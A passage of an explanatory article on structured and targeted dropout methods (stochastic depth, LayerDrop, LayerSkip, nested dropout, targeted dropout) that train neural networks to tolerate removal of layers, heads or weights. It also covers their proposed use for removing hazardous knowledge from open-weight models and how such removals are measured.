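# Structured and Targeted Dropout as Training for Safe Component Removal

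## What does it mean to remove part of a neural network safely?

Structured dropout and targeted dropout train a neural network so that it still works after its developers delete parts of it. Both are based on dropout, a 2012 technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step. The inventors of the two later methods wanted smaller and faster models. AI safety researchers instead want to be able to remove dangerous knowledge. If a model's knowledge of dangerous virology, for example, were confined to a removable part, a developer could publish the model without it.

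### What a network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. The weights are arranged in tables called matrices, and the basic step of the calculation multiplies a list of incoming numbers X by a weight matrix W to give a list of outgoing numbers, Y = XW. Each outgoing number belongs to one neuron, or unit, which corresponds to one column of W. The weights in that column set how much each incoming number contributes to the neuron's sum. The neuron usually then applies a simple non-linear function to this sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next.

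Most language models use a layered architecture called the transformer. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) describes each transformer layer as a pair of sub-layers. The first contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each updating the representation of every word with information from the surrounding words. The second is a feed-forward network, two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, which processes each position in the text separately.

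Around each sub-layer runs a residual connection, a bypass that adds the sub-layer's input to its output. This is what makes it thinkable to delete a whole layer. If y₍ᵢ₋₁₎ is the signal that enters block i, and fᵢ is the calculation inside the block, then the block's output is

yᵢ = y₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + fᵢ(y₍ᵢ₋₁₎).

A residual block computes yᵢ = y₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + fᵢ(y₍ᵢ₋₁₎), so removing fᵢ leaves yᵢ = y₍ᵢ₋₁₎. The next block still receives the signal from earlier blocks, without fᵢ's contribution. In a network without this bypass, each layer outputs only fᵢ(y₍ᵢ₋₁₎), so removing a layer gives the next one inputs quite unlike those it received in training.

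In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) took a plain 15-layer network and a residual network of 54 blocks, both trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, and deleted one layer or block at a time. Deleting any layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the residual network barely changed its accuracy, except at the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image, where accuracy fell modestly. They explain the difference by the number of routes through the residual network. The signal can go through or around each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block removes half of them. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, 2⁴⁴ routes remained and the error rate was around 0.2. The network tolerated these deletions without any preparation, but its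 error rose steadily as they deleted more blocks, and special training might slow that rise.

To train a network, a program runs an example through it (the forward pass) and scores the output with a loss, a number that is low when the output is good. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an already trained network, usually with far less data and a narrower purpose.

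### Removal and pruning

A component is any part of a network that can be deleted as a unit, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or an added module. Removing it means permanently setting its weights or its output to zero. This is called pruning when the goal is a smaller model and ablation when the goal is to test or delete a function, though the operation on the weights can be the same.

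Unstructured pruning removes single weights, typically the ones closest to zero. The matrices keep their shape and acquire holes. This can go remarkably far with little loss of accuracy, but, as *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) notes, the pruned network usually runs faster only with specialised hardware or software, since an ordinary chip spends as long multiplying by zero as by anything else. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads or layers, so the matrices really do shrink or disappear. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, put the trade-off this way: removing weights tends to preserve more of the network's performance, and removing units saves much more computation. (Not every structure saves time, though. Fan and colleagues point out that dropping attention heads leaves the running time where it was,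 because the heads usually run in parallel anyway.)

After unstructured pruning, engineers often have to do substantial retraining or fine-tuning to recover the lost accuracy, according to the survey *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025). Much of the appeal of dropout-based methods is that they move this work into the original training run.

### Dropout and DropConnect

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, not to help with pruning. Overfitting is the tendency of a large network to do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. They attributed it to co-adaptation, in which a neuron is helpful only in combination with several particular other neurons. So on each presentation of a training example, they omitted every hidden neuron (one that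 lies between the input and the output) with probability 0.5. Training then favours neurons that are useful whichever others are present. At test time all the neurons are active, twice as many as during training, so their outgoing weights are halved. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best earlier network of the same plain type made 160 errors. Dropout, together with a cap on the size of the weights, cut this to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the input pixels cut it to about 110.

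In the notation of Gomez and colleagues, dropout multiplies the input of a layer by a mask M, a list of ones and zeros in which each entry is independently zero with probability α, the drop rate:

Y = (X ⊙ M)W

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A year later Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, moved the mask from the units to the weights, so that M now has the shape of the weight matrix:

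Y = X(W ⊙ M)

Suppose a layer has the input X = (2, 1, 3) and two neurons, the first with weights (1, 4, −1) and the second with weights (0, 2, 1). With no mask, the first neuron's output is 2·1 + 1·4 + 3·(−1) = 3 and the second's is 2·0 + 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. Dropout with the mask M = (1, 0, 1) removes the middle input for both neurons, so X ⊙ M is (2, 0, 3) and the outputs become −1 and 3. DropConnect can remove the middle input for the first neuron alone. If its mask has a single zero, at the weight 4, the outputs are −1 and 5.

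In this example, halving the weights gives outputs of 1.5 and 2.5, which are exactly the averages over all eight possible dropout masks at α = 0.5. The match is only approximate in a network with several layers and non-linear functions between them, though Hinton and colleagues found it very close in practice.

Dropout uses a new mask at each training step to switch off a random set of units, so each step is a small trial of removal. Gomez and colleagues built on the observation that a network trained this way already tolerates the loss of a random set of units, so one might choose masks that resemble the intended removal. Structured dropout switches off whole groups of weights together. In LayerDrop, which Fan and colleagues introduced, each group is an entire transformer layer. Targeted dropout instead limits the mask to the weights or units that currently rank as least important.

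### Three tests of a safe removal

People who call a removal safe may mean that the rest of the model still works, that an unwanted capability is gone, or that the capability stays gone after further training. A removal can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so each needs its own measure.

All of the measures depend on dividing the data into a retain set, on which performance should stay good, and a forget set, which carries the capability to be removed. The division can be quite crude. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) took a collection of simple children's stories and put every story containing "forest", "tree", "woodland" or a plural of these into the forget set, a fifth of the total, and the rest into the retain set.

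Write θ for the weights of the trained network and θ∖c for the same weights after the removal of component c. Write L_retain and L_forget for the average loss on the two sets, measured on examples held back from training. Then

removal cost of c = L_retain(θ∖c) − L_retain(θ)

removal effect of c = L_forget(θ∖c) − L_forget(θ)

A component is removal-robust if its removal cost is low. A single component designated in advance is removal-selective if its removal cost is low and its removal effect is high.

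The rise in loss on the targeted texts and the rise on other texts mean little unless they are read together. In a further experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model of 0.7 billion weights so that virology would be concentrated in one block of neurons, then zeroed that block. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text, so they had damaged the model in general. They then fine-tuned it for 32 steps on web text and, to test robustness, briefly retrained it on two of the hazardous texts. After this, the rises were 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on web text, a much better ratio but a much smaller effect. The results therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher measures before or after repair.

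The removal effect can also overstate how much a model has lost. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small bilingual model and then removed the part meant to hold its Spanish. After such a removal, the model may simply give all Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if it has retained information about which Spanish word should follow which. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a correction to the output probabilities before comparing losses in this experiment.

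Relearning cost is the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring the forget loss back to that of a model from which nothing was removed. It cannot be inferred from the removal effect. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example with RMU, a method that fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal representations of the forget data, without deleting any component. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the original model scored 83.2% and the RMU version 44.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the RMU version recovered to 78.3%.

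Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured relearning directly by counting the tokens of forget data needed to return to the baseline loss. The RMU version needed 13 million tokens, and a version in which they had zeroed a designated set of heads and neurons needed 92 million. A model trained from the start without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million. This last figure is the useful comparison, because even a model that has never seen biology text will learn it if given enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget data. It also distinguishes fine-tuning on the forgotten material from fine-tuning on harmless data that do not overlap with it, since both can bring the material back. Any measurement of relearning therefore needs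 to be reported with a description of the fine-tuning data.

### Why people want removable parts

Fan and colleagues designed LayerDrop to reduce repeated training. A company that wants one translation model for servers and another for phones would normally train each separately, or prune a large model and fine-tune it again for each size. With LayerDrop, the company trains one deep model and removes layers to fit each device.

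The safety motive is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the leading proprietary models in capability. Anyone with the weights can remove external safeguards and fine-tune the model on anything, so a developer worried about misuse has reason to remove hazardous knowledge before release. Jin and colleagues want the removal to be thorough, do little general damage and survive later fine-tuning. They also want the developer to keep the full version for authorised users such as defensive researchers. A removable part suits this last goal because one training run yields both the full model and the model without that part.

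The obvious alternative is never to train on the hazardous text. This works fairly well. The Singapore document cites a finding that, compared with post-training methods, filtering out text related to biohazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning. But hazardous text is hard to label accurately. Shilov and colleagues cite one classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant, and using it discards over 8% of the training data.

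LayerDrop and targeted dropout were designed for pruning, not for removing particular knowledge. Their evaluations tested how well the pruned network still did its task, which amounts to measuring removal cost, and used no forget set to measure removal effect. The ideal component to prune is one whose deletion changes nothing on any data, so its removal cost and removal effect are both zero. A developer could delete many such layers from a model and publish it with its hazardous knowledge intact.

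## How does dropping whole layers during training make them removable?

Researchers first skipped layers at random to make very deep networks easier to train, and they kept every layer in the finished network. Three years later, researchers applied the same trick to deleting layers.

### Stochastic depth

By 2016 the best image classifiers had more than a hundred layers and took weeks to train. The gradient could also shrink to almost nothing on its way back to the early layers, which then learned very slowly. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, wanted a network that was short during training and deep afterwards. For each mini-batch, the small group of examples that a program processes in one training step, they switched off residual blocks at random. Block i then computes

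yᵢ = y₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + bᵢ fᵢ(y₍ᵢ₋₁₎),

where bᵢ is 1 with a survival probability sᵢ and 0 otherwise. (Their blocks also apply a ReLU to the sum, which makes no difference when bᵢ is 0.) The survival probability falls in a straight line from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, because the early blocks extract simple features on which all the later ones depend. In a network of 54 blocks this leaves about 40 active on an average step. A skipped block needs neither a forward nor a backward pass, so training took about a quarter less time.

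For testing, Huang and colleagues switched all 54 blocks back on and multiplied each fᵢ by sᵢ, so that each block contributed as much as it had on average in training. The error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 6.41% to 5.25%. On the much larger ImageNet, it rose slightly, from 21.78% to 21.98%.

*Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) found that networks trained with stochastic depth tolerate skipped layers after deployment, and it focused mainly on this by-product rather than on the faster training. LayerDrop had already done the same for transformers.

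### How LayerDrop works

Fan and colleagues adapted the mask M of DropConnect by requiring M[i] = M[j] whenever weights i and j belong to the same layer, so that each layer is kept or dropped as a whole. At each training step, the program randomly keeps or drops each layer, runs the text through the kept layers, and updates only those. Residual connections carry the signal past the dropped layers. The drop rate p is the same at every depth, whereas Huang and colleagues increased it towards the output.

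The effect on removal follows from what the training minimises. Ordinary training lowers L(θ), the loss of the complete network. LayerDrop training lowers an average over all possible masks m,

Σₘ P(m) L(θ ⊙ m), with P(m) = p^(layers dropped) × (1 − p)^(layers kept).

This sum includes the losses of the shallower networks, so gradient descent optimizes them directly. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Drop Dropout*, based on the published code, that LayerDrop does not rescale the surviving layers during or after training. A pruned network is therefore one that could have been sampled during training, and it needs no adjustment.

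With N layers, an average of N(1 − p) are active. A developer who plans to keep r layers can match training to that plan by choosing

p* = 1 − r/N.

(The paper's sentence around this formula misprints "r groups" as "p groups".) To keep 8 of 16 layers, p* is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. But Fan and colleagues used p = 0.2 in nearly all their experiments, which leaves 12.8 of 16 layers active on average, and recommended 0.5 only for developers who want very small models. They observed that networks tolerate more pruning than the drop rate suggests.

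At a drop rate of p = 0.2, all the layers of a 16-layer model are active together on only 2.8% of training steps, and eight or fewer are active on 0.7%. Any particular set of eight layers comes up about once in 2.3 million steps. So a model pruned to eight layers has had practically no training in that exact form, and its performance must carry over from training with other combinations of layers.

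### What LayerDrop achieved

LayerDrop improved the networks even before any layers were removed. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikitext-103, a 100-million-word text collection. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. A 16-layer transformer had a test perplexity of 18.7 without LayerDrop and 18.3 with it. A 40-layer version with LayerDrop reached 17.7, but it also had more weights (423 million, compared with 247 million). For English–German translation, they used BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. LayerDrop raised the score of a model with six encoder layers (those that read the source sentence) from 29.3 to 29.6, and a model with twelve reached 30.2. Without LayerDrop, the twelve-layer encoder diverged, meaning its training never settled. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that better starting weights might also have fixed this.

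Transformers trained with LayerDrop and then pruned, without fine-tuning, did better across a range of depths than models trained from scratch at each smaller depth. The comparison covered language modelling, translation and summarisation. Transformers trained without LayerDrop and pruned in the same way did badly.

The most complete results are for RoBERTa, a model that turns sentences into representations for other tasks. Fan and colleagues trained a 12-layer version with LayerDrop, kept six or three of its layers, and fine-tuned the result on each of four tasks: inference between sentences (MNLI), paraphrase detection (MRPC), matching questions to answers (QNLI) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models pretrained on the same text.

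| Layers | How the model was made | MNLI | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | trained from scratch | 82.3 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| 6 | pruned from LayerDrop model | 82.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| 3 | trained from scratch | 78.1 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| 3 | pruned from LayerDrop model | 78.6 | 75.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |

LayerDrop won five of these eight comparisons, mostly by less than a point. It lost narrowly on QNLI at both depths, and the three-layer model lost by 4.3 points on MRPC. With more pretraining text, the pruned three-layer model reached 79.4 on MRPC, but this only matched a small model pretrained on less text. These results suggest that pruning produced models about as good as purpose-built ones, from a single pretraining run. Because the pruned models were all fine-tuned on the task after pruning, the table does not measure how much performance is lost from removing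 layers alone.

A separate check on language modelling does bear on how much repair is needed. A 16-layer model pruned to eight layers had a validation perplexity of 20.78 straight after the deletion, and further fine-tuning moved this only to 20.56. In terms of loss that is an improvement of about 0.01. (The 18.3 above comes from the test set, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the removal cost.)

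### Which deletions work

After LayerDrop training, one still has to choose which layers to delete, and Fan and colleagues tried three ways of doing so. The simplest deletes every other layer. The second tries many combinations on validation data and keeps the best. The third learns a separate drop rate for each layer during training, with the rates constrained to average p, and keeps a fixed set of the highest-scoring layers. The second and third methods were only marginally better than deleting every other layer.

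(Their formula for the simple rule removes the layers whose depth is divisible by ⌊1/p⌋, where p is now the fraction to prune. At p = 0.75 this would delete the whole network, so the three-layer RoBERTa models must have used some other spacing.)

Deleting several consecutive layers harmed the model, especially when they were its first or last half. Fan and colleagues explain that such a model can no longer process the input properly or turn its internal signal into a prediction over the vocabulary. They also pruned random sets of eight of the 16 layers and averaged the perplexity over 20 pruned models for each layer. The layers nearest the input and output mattered most.

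How often each mask occurs in training cannot by itself explain this difference. Deleting layers 9 to 16 and deleting every second layer both remove eight layers, so at p = 0.2 the two masks are equally rare. But the surviving layers receive very different inputs. After alternate deletion, each one follows a gap of a single layer, which happens to a layer on about 16% of training steps. A gap of eight layers in a given place occurs on fewer than three steps in a million. A layer probably works well after gaps that were common in training, regardless of what happens elsewhere in the network.

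The size of the dropped group also matters. Fan and colleagues found that dropping attention heads alone gave worse results than dropping layers, although dropping both together helped. They saw no large difference between dropping whole layers and dropping their attention and feed-forward sub-layers independently, but expected dropping sub-layers to work better in very deep networks. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues later found that dropping whole layers gave a slightly lower validation loss than dropping sub-layers (2.170 versus 2.174) in a language model with 503 million weights and a drop rate of 0.1.

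### Dropping attention heads

Dropping attention heads during training can still be useful for preventing a few of them from dominating, as happens in many transformers. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) switches off whole heads at random and scales up the remaining heads to compensate. The drop rate starts high because the dominant heads emerge very early in training. It then falls to zero and rises again towards the end, when overfitting is the greater danger. On English–German translation, the baseline scored 28.7 BLEU, a constant drop rate gave 29.2 and this V-shaped schedule gave 29.4. Ordinary dropout inside the attention layers gave no gain.

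To see whether heads had become easier to remove, Zhou and colleagues deleted the most important head from one layer at a time. Among the heads that connect the output sentence to the source sentence, this lowered BLEU by an average of 1.05 in the ordinary model and 0.70 in the DropHead model. Among the encoder's own heads, the drop was 0.47 in the ordinary model and 0.28 in the DropHead model. The DropHead model also lost less performance when they pruned many heads at once. DropHead therefore reduces the damage from removing heads, partly by making the most important head less important, which differs from confining a function to one place.

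### Making the last layers removable

The last half of a network is still hard to delete after training with LayerDrop. It would be the most convenient part to delete, because a program could stop early and read off the answer. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trained language models for this kind of deletion with two changes.

The first is a drop rate that rises with depth, from zero at the first layer to a maximum of 0.1 or 0.2 at the last, so that the model relies less on its later layers. The second change concerns the output matrix, which turns the final signal into word probabilities. In ordinary training this matrix only ever receives the signal from the last layer. LayerSkip also feeds it the signals from intermediate layers, scores the resulting predictions, and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses,

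J = Σₗ wₗ × (loss when the model stops after layer l),

in which the weights wₗ add up to one and grow towards the last layer. Including every layer at every step slowed training and reduced the accuracy of the complete model, so Elhoushi and colleagues rotated through the layers, with only some of them contributing on a given step.

LayerSkip applied this to an existing 32-layer model, Llama 2 7B, by training it on a further 52 billion tokens. When the original model stopped after layer 16, its perplexity on Wikipedia was 1,900, too high to be useful. After LayerSkip training it was 8.12, compared with 4.30 for all 32 layers. Factual recall suffered much more than fluency. On NaturalQuestions, a test with open-ended answers, the first 16 layers of the LayerSkip model scored 4.1%, compared with 23.2% for the complete model. Deleting layers can therefore seem to do little harm when measured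 by perplexity, yet remove most of a particular ability.

The complete model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, also fell, from 46.0% to 43.1%. The newer Llama 3 8B, which received 419 billion further tokens, fell from 66.5% to 60.5%. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that this happened because the middle layers of Llama 3 were far less usable to begin with, with a perplexity of around 110,000. In a smaller model trained from scratch, they found that the perplexity at the middle layer rises during ordinary training unless the early-exit loss holds it down. This suggests that it is easier to train a model to tolerate layer removal from the beginning than to add that tolerance to a finished model.

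LayerSkip's main practical use keeps every layer in the model. The early layers draft several words, and the later layers check the draft in one pass and correct it. This made text generation between 1.34 and 2.16 times as fast. There was little or no loss of quality, because the complete model still determines the final text.

### What it costs in a modern language model

The 2019 LayerDrop experiments used fairly small datasets, on which a network trains on the same text many times and any protection against overfitting helps. Large language models usually train on each text once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained this way were most capable without dropout. That finding is about ordinary dropout, but developers had already largely stopped using any kind of dropout in pretraining.

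Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker Cerebras, ran more than 2,400 training experiments to find out whether dropping layers is worthwhile. One comparison used models of 906 million weights, all trained for the same number of steps. Without dropout, the validation loss was 1.953. A constant drop rate of 0.2 saved 20% of the computation but raised the loss to 2.008. They then made the drop rate increase with depth and decline to zero during training. With this schedule, the loss was 1.983 at the same 20% saving, 1.955 at a 10% saving, and 1.951 at a 5% saving, which was slightly better than without dropout.

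Mild layer dropping therefore barely hurts the model's performance. But the tolerance for deletion depends on the average drop rate over all of training, so a developer who wants a lot of tolerance has to accept some loss in performance. The relative loss shrank as the models grew, at least from 271 to 906 million weights.

When inference stopped before the last layer, models trained with a declining drop rate did about as well as models trained with a constant rate and the same saving in computation, and far better than models trained without dropout. This was true even though training under the declining schedule ends with every layer present. Exposure to missing layers early in training apparently has a lasting effect.

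The experiments also give good evidence that networks come to tolerate the kinds of deletion they meet in training. When Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues dropped only alternate layers during training, the models coped best with skipped layers in the middle but were no better at stopping early. When the drop rate increased with depth, the models stopped early well and tolerated skipped middle layers less well. (They trace the alternating pattern to LayerDrop. Fan and colleagues, however, describe a single drop rate for all layers, with alternate layers removed only at the pruning stage.)

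### Nested dropout and elastic models

Nested dropout fixes the order of removal in advance, whereas independent masks let a developer choose between many deletions. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) applied it to autoencoders, networks that compress each example into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list, in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*. Each training step draws a cut-off k at random and sets every number after the k-th to zero, as described in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020).

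If a list has four numbers and each cut-off from 1 to 4 is equally likely, the first number is present on every training step, the second on three-quarters of them, the third on half and the fourth on a quarter. The fourth is never present without the other three. Training therefore favours putting the most useful information in the first number and refinements in the later ones. For an autoencoder with a linear decoder, Rippel and colleagues proved that the result is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and ranks them. Keeping the first k components then gives the smallest possible squared error for any linear reconstruction from k numbers, but there is no such proof for deeper networks.

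*MatFormer* (2023), from Google DeepMind and three universities, applied nesting to the transformer. It orders the neurons in each feed-forward network and defines four sizes: the first eighth, quarter, or half of the neurons, or all of them. Each training step picks one size at random and uses it in every layer. If the four sizes are equally likely, the first eighth of the neurons take part in every step and the last half in only a quarter of the steps.

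MatFormer yields submodels with as few as 582 million weights from a model with 850 million. At each of the four trained sizes, the submodel had a lower validation loss than a separately trained model. A developer can also choose a different size in each layer, which gives 4ˡ possible models for l layers. Training never used these mixed models, but they performed about as well as expected for their size, as long as the size changed only gradually from layer to layer. With 55% of the full model's computation available, a mixed submodel lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, compared with 2 for the nearest trained size.

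The MatFormer paper says the extra models, which are the mixed sizes in between, require no additional training compute. For its scaling experiments, however, it states the amount of training text per size and compares the total compute with that of training the four baselines separately, so a MatFormer run of this kind takes more compute than training one ordinary model on one baseline's share of text.

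Nested training fixes in advance that the neurons at the end of the order are the removable ones, which is one part of removal-selectivity. But the program draws the width without regard to the text it is processing, so training doesn't direct a chosen subject to the outer neurons. They learn whatever reduces the loss once the inner ones are in place.

Two NVIDIA papers, *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) and *Star Elastic* (2026), apply the many-models-in-one approach to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) applies it to networks that run the same block of layers several times. Varying the number of passes during training produced one model that works with one to five passes. A model trained with a fixed number of passes did better at that number but worse at all the others, and increasingly worse the further they were from it. Dropping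 a pass saves time but no memory, since all the passes share the same weights.

*ShellElastic* (2026) offers a firmer guarantee about width. In MatFormer, the internal signals of a narrow model differ from those of a wide one, so each width needs its own pass through the network. In ShellElastic, the narrow model's signals are part of the wide model's, so a single pass serves every width, and training the whole family takes about as much computation as training its widest member. A narrow model cut out of the large one then gives exactly the same outputs as it did inside it, with no further training. The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of those outputs, so a narrow model may still predict text less well than a wide one.

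## How does dropping the least important weights make them removable?

LayerDrop gives every layer the same chance of being dropped, although a developer will later delete only some of them. Targeted dropout switches off only the parts the developer expects to delete. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in a workshop paper and published the full experiments a year later.

### How the method works

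The method needs a quick way to rank parts by importance, and Gomez and colleagues used magnitude, the distance from zero. For single weights, they compared the weights that feed the same neuron. For whole units, they compared the neurons of a layer by the square root of the sum of their squared weights. Each training step then does the following:

1. Rank the weights (or units) by their current magnitude.
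2. Take the lowest share γ as candidates.
3. Drop each candidate independently with probability α.
4. Run the examples through what remains, compute the gradients for the remaining weights, and update them.

The next step ranks all the weights again, including those just dropped. After training, the developer deletes the lowest-ranked weights for good, without fine-tuning.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, 4, −2, 0.5), with γ = 0.75 and α = 0.66. The candidates for dropping are the three smallest in magnitude, 0.5, 1 and −2. The weight 4 stays on every step, and each candidate stays on about a third of steps. On average, 1 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.02 of the four weights remain. In general, the average share that remains is 1 − γα, which here is 1 − 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.505.

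### Why the ranking reinforces itself

Gomez and colleagues explain the effect with an imaginary network made of two separate halves. Each half can produce the right answer alone, and the network outputs the average of their answers. If the second half has the smaller weights, targeted dropout keeps disrupting it, which spoils the average. Since the first half already gives the right answer, the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the second half's output weights towards zero. Those weights then rank even lower, so targeted dropout continues to target the second half.

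Dropping candidates at random lets a small weight recover. A dropped weight has a gradient of zero on that step, because changing it would not change the output. If α were 1 from the start, the weights that were smallest at the start of training would never change. With α = 0.66, a candidate still receives updates on about a third of steps. If these updates make it large enough to leave the bottom 75%, it can no longer be dropped, and another weight becomes a candidate.

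As with LayerDrop, the network practically never trains in its final pruned form. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights, 75 of them are candidates, and the chance that all 75 are dropped at once is 0.66⁷⁵, about three in a hundred trillion. So the network must tolerate pruning mainly because the candidates have become unimportant, and less because it has trained with all of them absent.

### Estimating the damage from a deletion

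To check whether the candidates really had become unimportant, Gomez and colleagues estimated how much the loss would change on pruning. Let d be a list with one entry per weight, equal to θᵢ if weight i is to be removed and 0 otherwise, so that θ − d is the pruned network. Then

|L(θ − d) − L(θ)| ≈ |−∇L·d + ½ dᵀHd|,

where ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ gives the rate at which the slope of the loss along weight i changes as weight j grows. If training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, only the second term is left:

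½ Σᵢ Σⱼ θᵢ Hᵢⱼ θⱼ, summed over the removed weights.

For example, if the two removed weights are 0.1 and 0.2, and H has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the estimated rise in loss is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.07. Halving both weights cuts the estimate to a quarter of that, 0.0175. The estimate also falls if the loss surface becomes flatter, which makes the entries of H smaller.

Gomez and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. They trained one normally and the other with targeted dropout, using γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5. The estimated change in loss from deleting the smallest 75% of weights was 0.1207 for the ordinary network and 0.0146 for the other, about an eighth as much. Pruning lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 38.11% to 26.13%, while the accuracy of the network trained with targeted dropout barely changed, going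 from 40.09% to 40.14%.

The formula is reliable only for small changes, and deleting three-quarters of the weights is a large change, so the measured accuracies are better evidence than the estimate. However, they come from one very small network of each kind.

### Results on small photographs

The main experiments also used CIFAR-10, with ResNet-32, a 32-layer residual network. The table shows the percentage accuracy after Gomez and colleagues deleted increasing shares of the weights. Random guessing would score 10%.

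| Training | 0% deleted | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no dropout | 93.71 | 92.20 | 81.88 | 32.02 | 14.63 |
| ordinary dropout of weights, α = 0.25 | 93.62 | 93.07 | 72.29 | 19.84 | 10.05 |
| targeted, γ = 0.50, α = 0.50 | 93.03 | 92.99 | 92.22 | 84.03 | 28.27 |
| targeted, γ = 0.75, α = 0.66 | 92.64 | 92.65 | 92.66 | 91.86 | 67.58 |
| targeted, γ = 0.90, α = 0.75 | 92.53 | 92.54 | 92.56 | 92.54 | 92.48 |

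With the strongest setting, deleting 90% of the weights barely reduced accuracy. The third row gives the fairest comparison with ordinary dropout, because both methods drop a quarter of the weights on an average step. With 80% of the weights deleted, accuracy was 84.03% for targeted dropout and 19.84% for ordinary dropout.

Ordinary dropout helped slightly when half the weights were deleted and did harm from 70% onwards. It did much more harm when Gomez and colleagues deleted whole units:

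| Training | 0% deleted | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no dropout | 93.69 | 80.34 | 12.63 | 11.70 | 9.99 |
| ordinary dropout of units, α = 0.25 | 92.43 | 25.05 | 9.97 | 10.01 | 9.95 |
| targeted, γ = 0.50, α = 0.50 | 92.21 | 91.63 | 88.41 | 17.41 | 10.63 |
| targeted, γ = 0.75, α = 0.33 | 90.46 | 83.55 | 28.88 | 17.84 | 10.87 |
| targeted, γ = 0.75, α = 0.90 | 89.78 | 89.79 | 90.05 | 90.03 | 34.18 |

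This casts doubt on the idea that any dropout prepares a network for pruning. Ordinary dropout trains the network to cope with losing a random quarter of its units, whereas pruning permanently removes the smallest units all at once. Random dropping also creates no particular pressure to move useful work out of the small units during training.

Targeted dropout protects accuracy only up to roughly the share of units targeted in training (γ). With γ = 0.75 and α = 0.90, accuracy was 90.03% with 70% of units deleted and 34.18% with 80% deleted. With γ = 0.50, it was 88.41% with 50% deleted and 26.55% with 60% deleted. A developer therefore has to decide before training roughly how much to delete.

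The drop rate α also matters. The two middle targeted settings in the table both drop about a quarter of the units on an average step. But with half the units deleted after training, the network trained by dropping half of a smaller group kept 88.41%, while the one trained by dropping a third of a larger group kept 28.88%. When α is 0.33, each candidate is present two-thirds of the time, so the rest of the network can still depend on it.

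Two of the paper's tables report different results for the same unit setting, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.66. At 70% deleted, one gives 75.47% and the other 55.98%, so small differences between settings mean little.

The other problem concerns batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside an image network using averages stored during training. Peste, Vladu and colleagues (2022), in *CrAM*, note that deleting many weights at once makes these averages wrong. They recompute the averages from 1,000 training images after pruning, without changing any weights. Gomez and colleagues do not describe doing this. Some of the collapse in the untreated networks may therefore come from outdated averages, which could have been corrected with little computation.

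### Harder tasks

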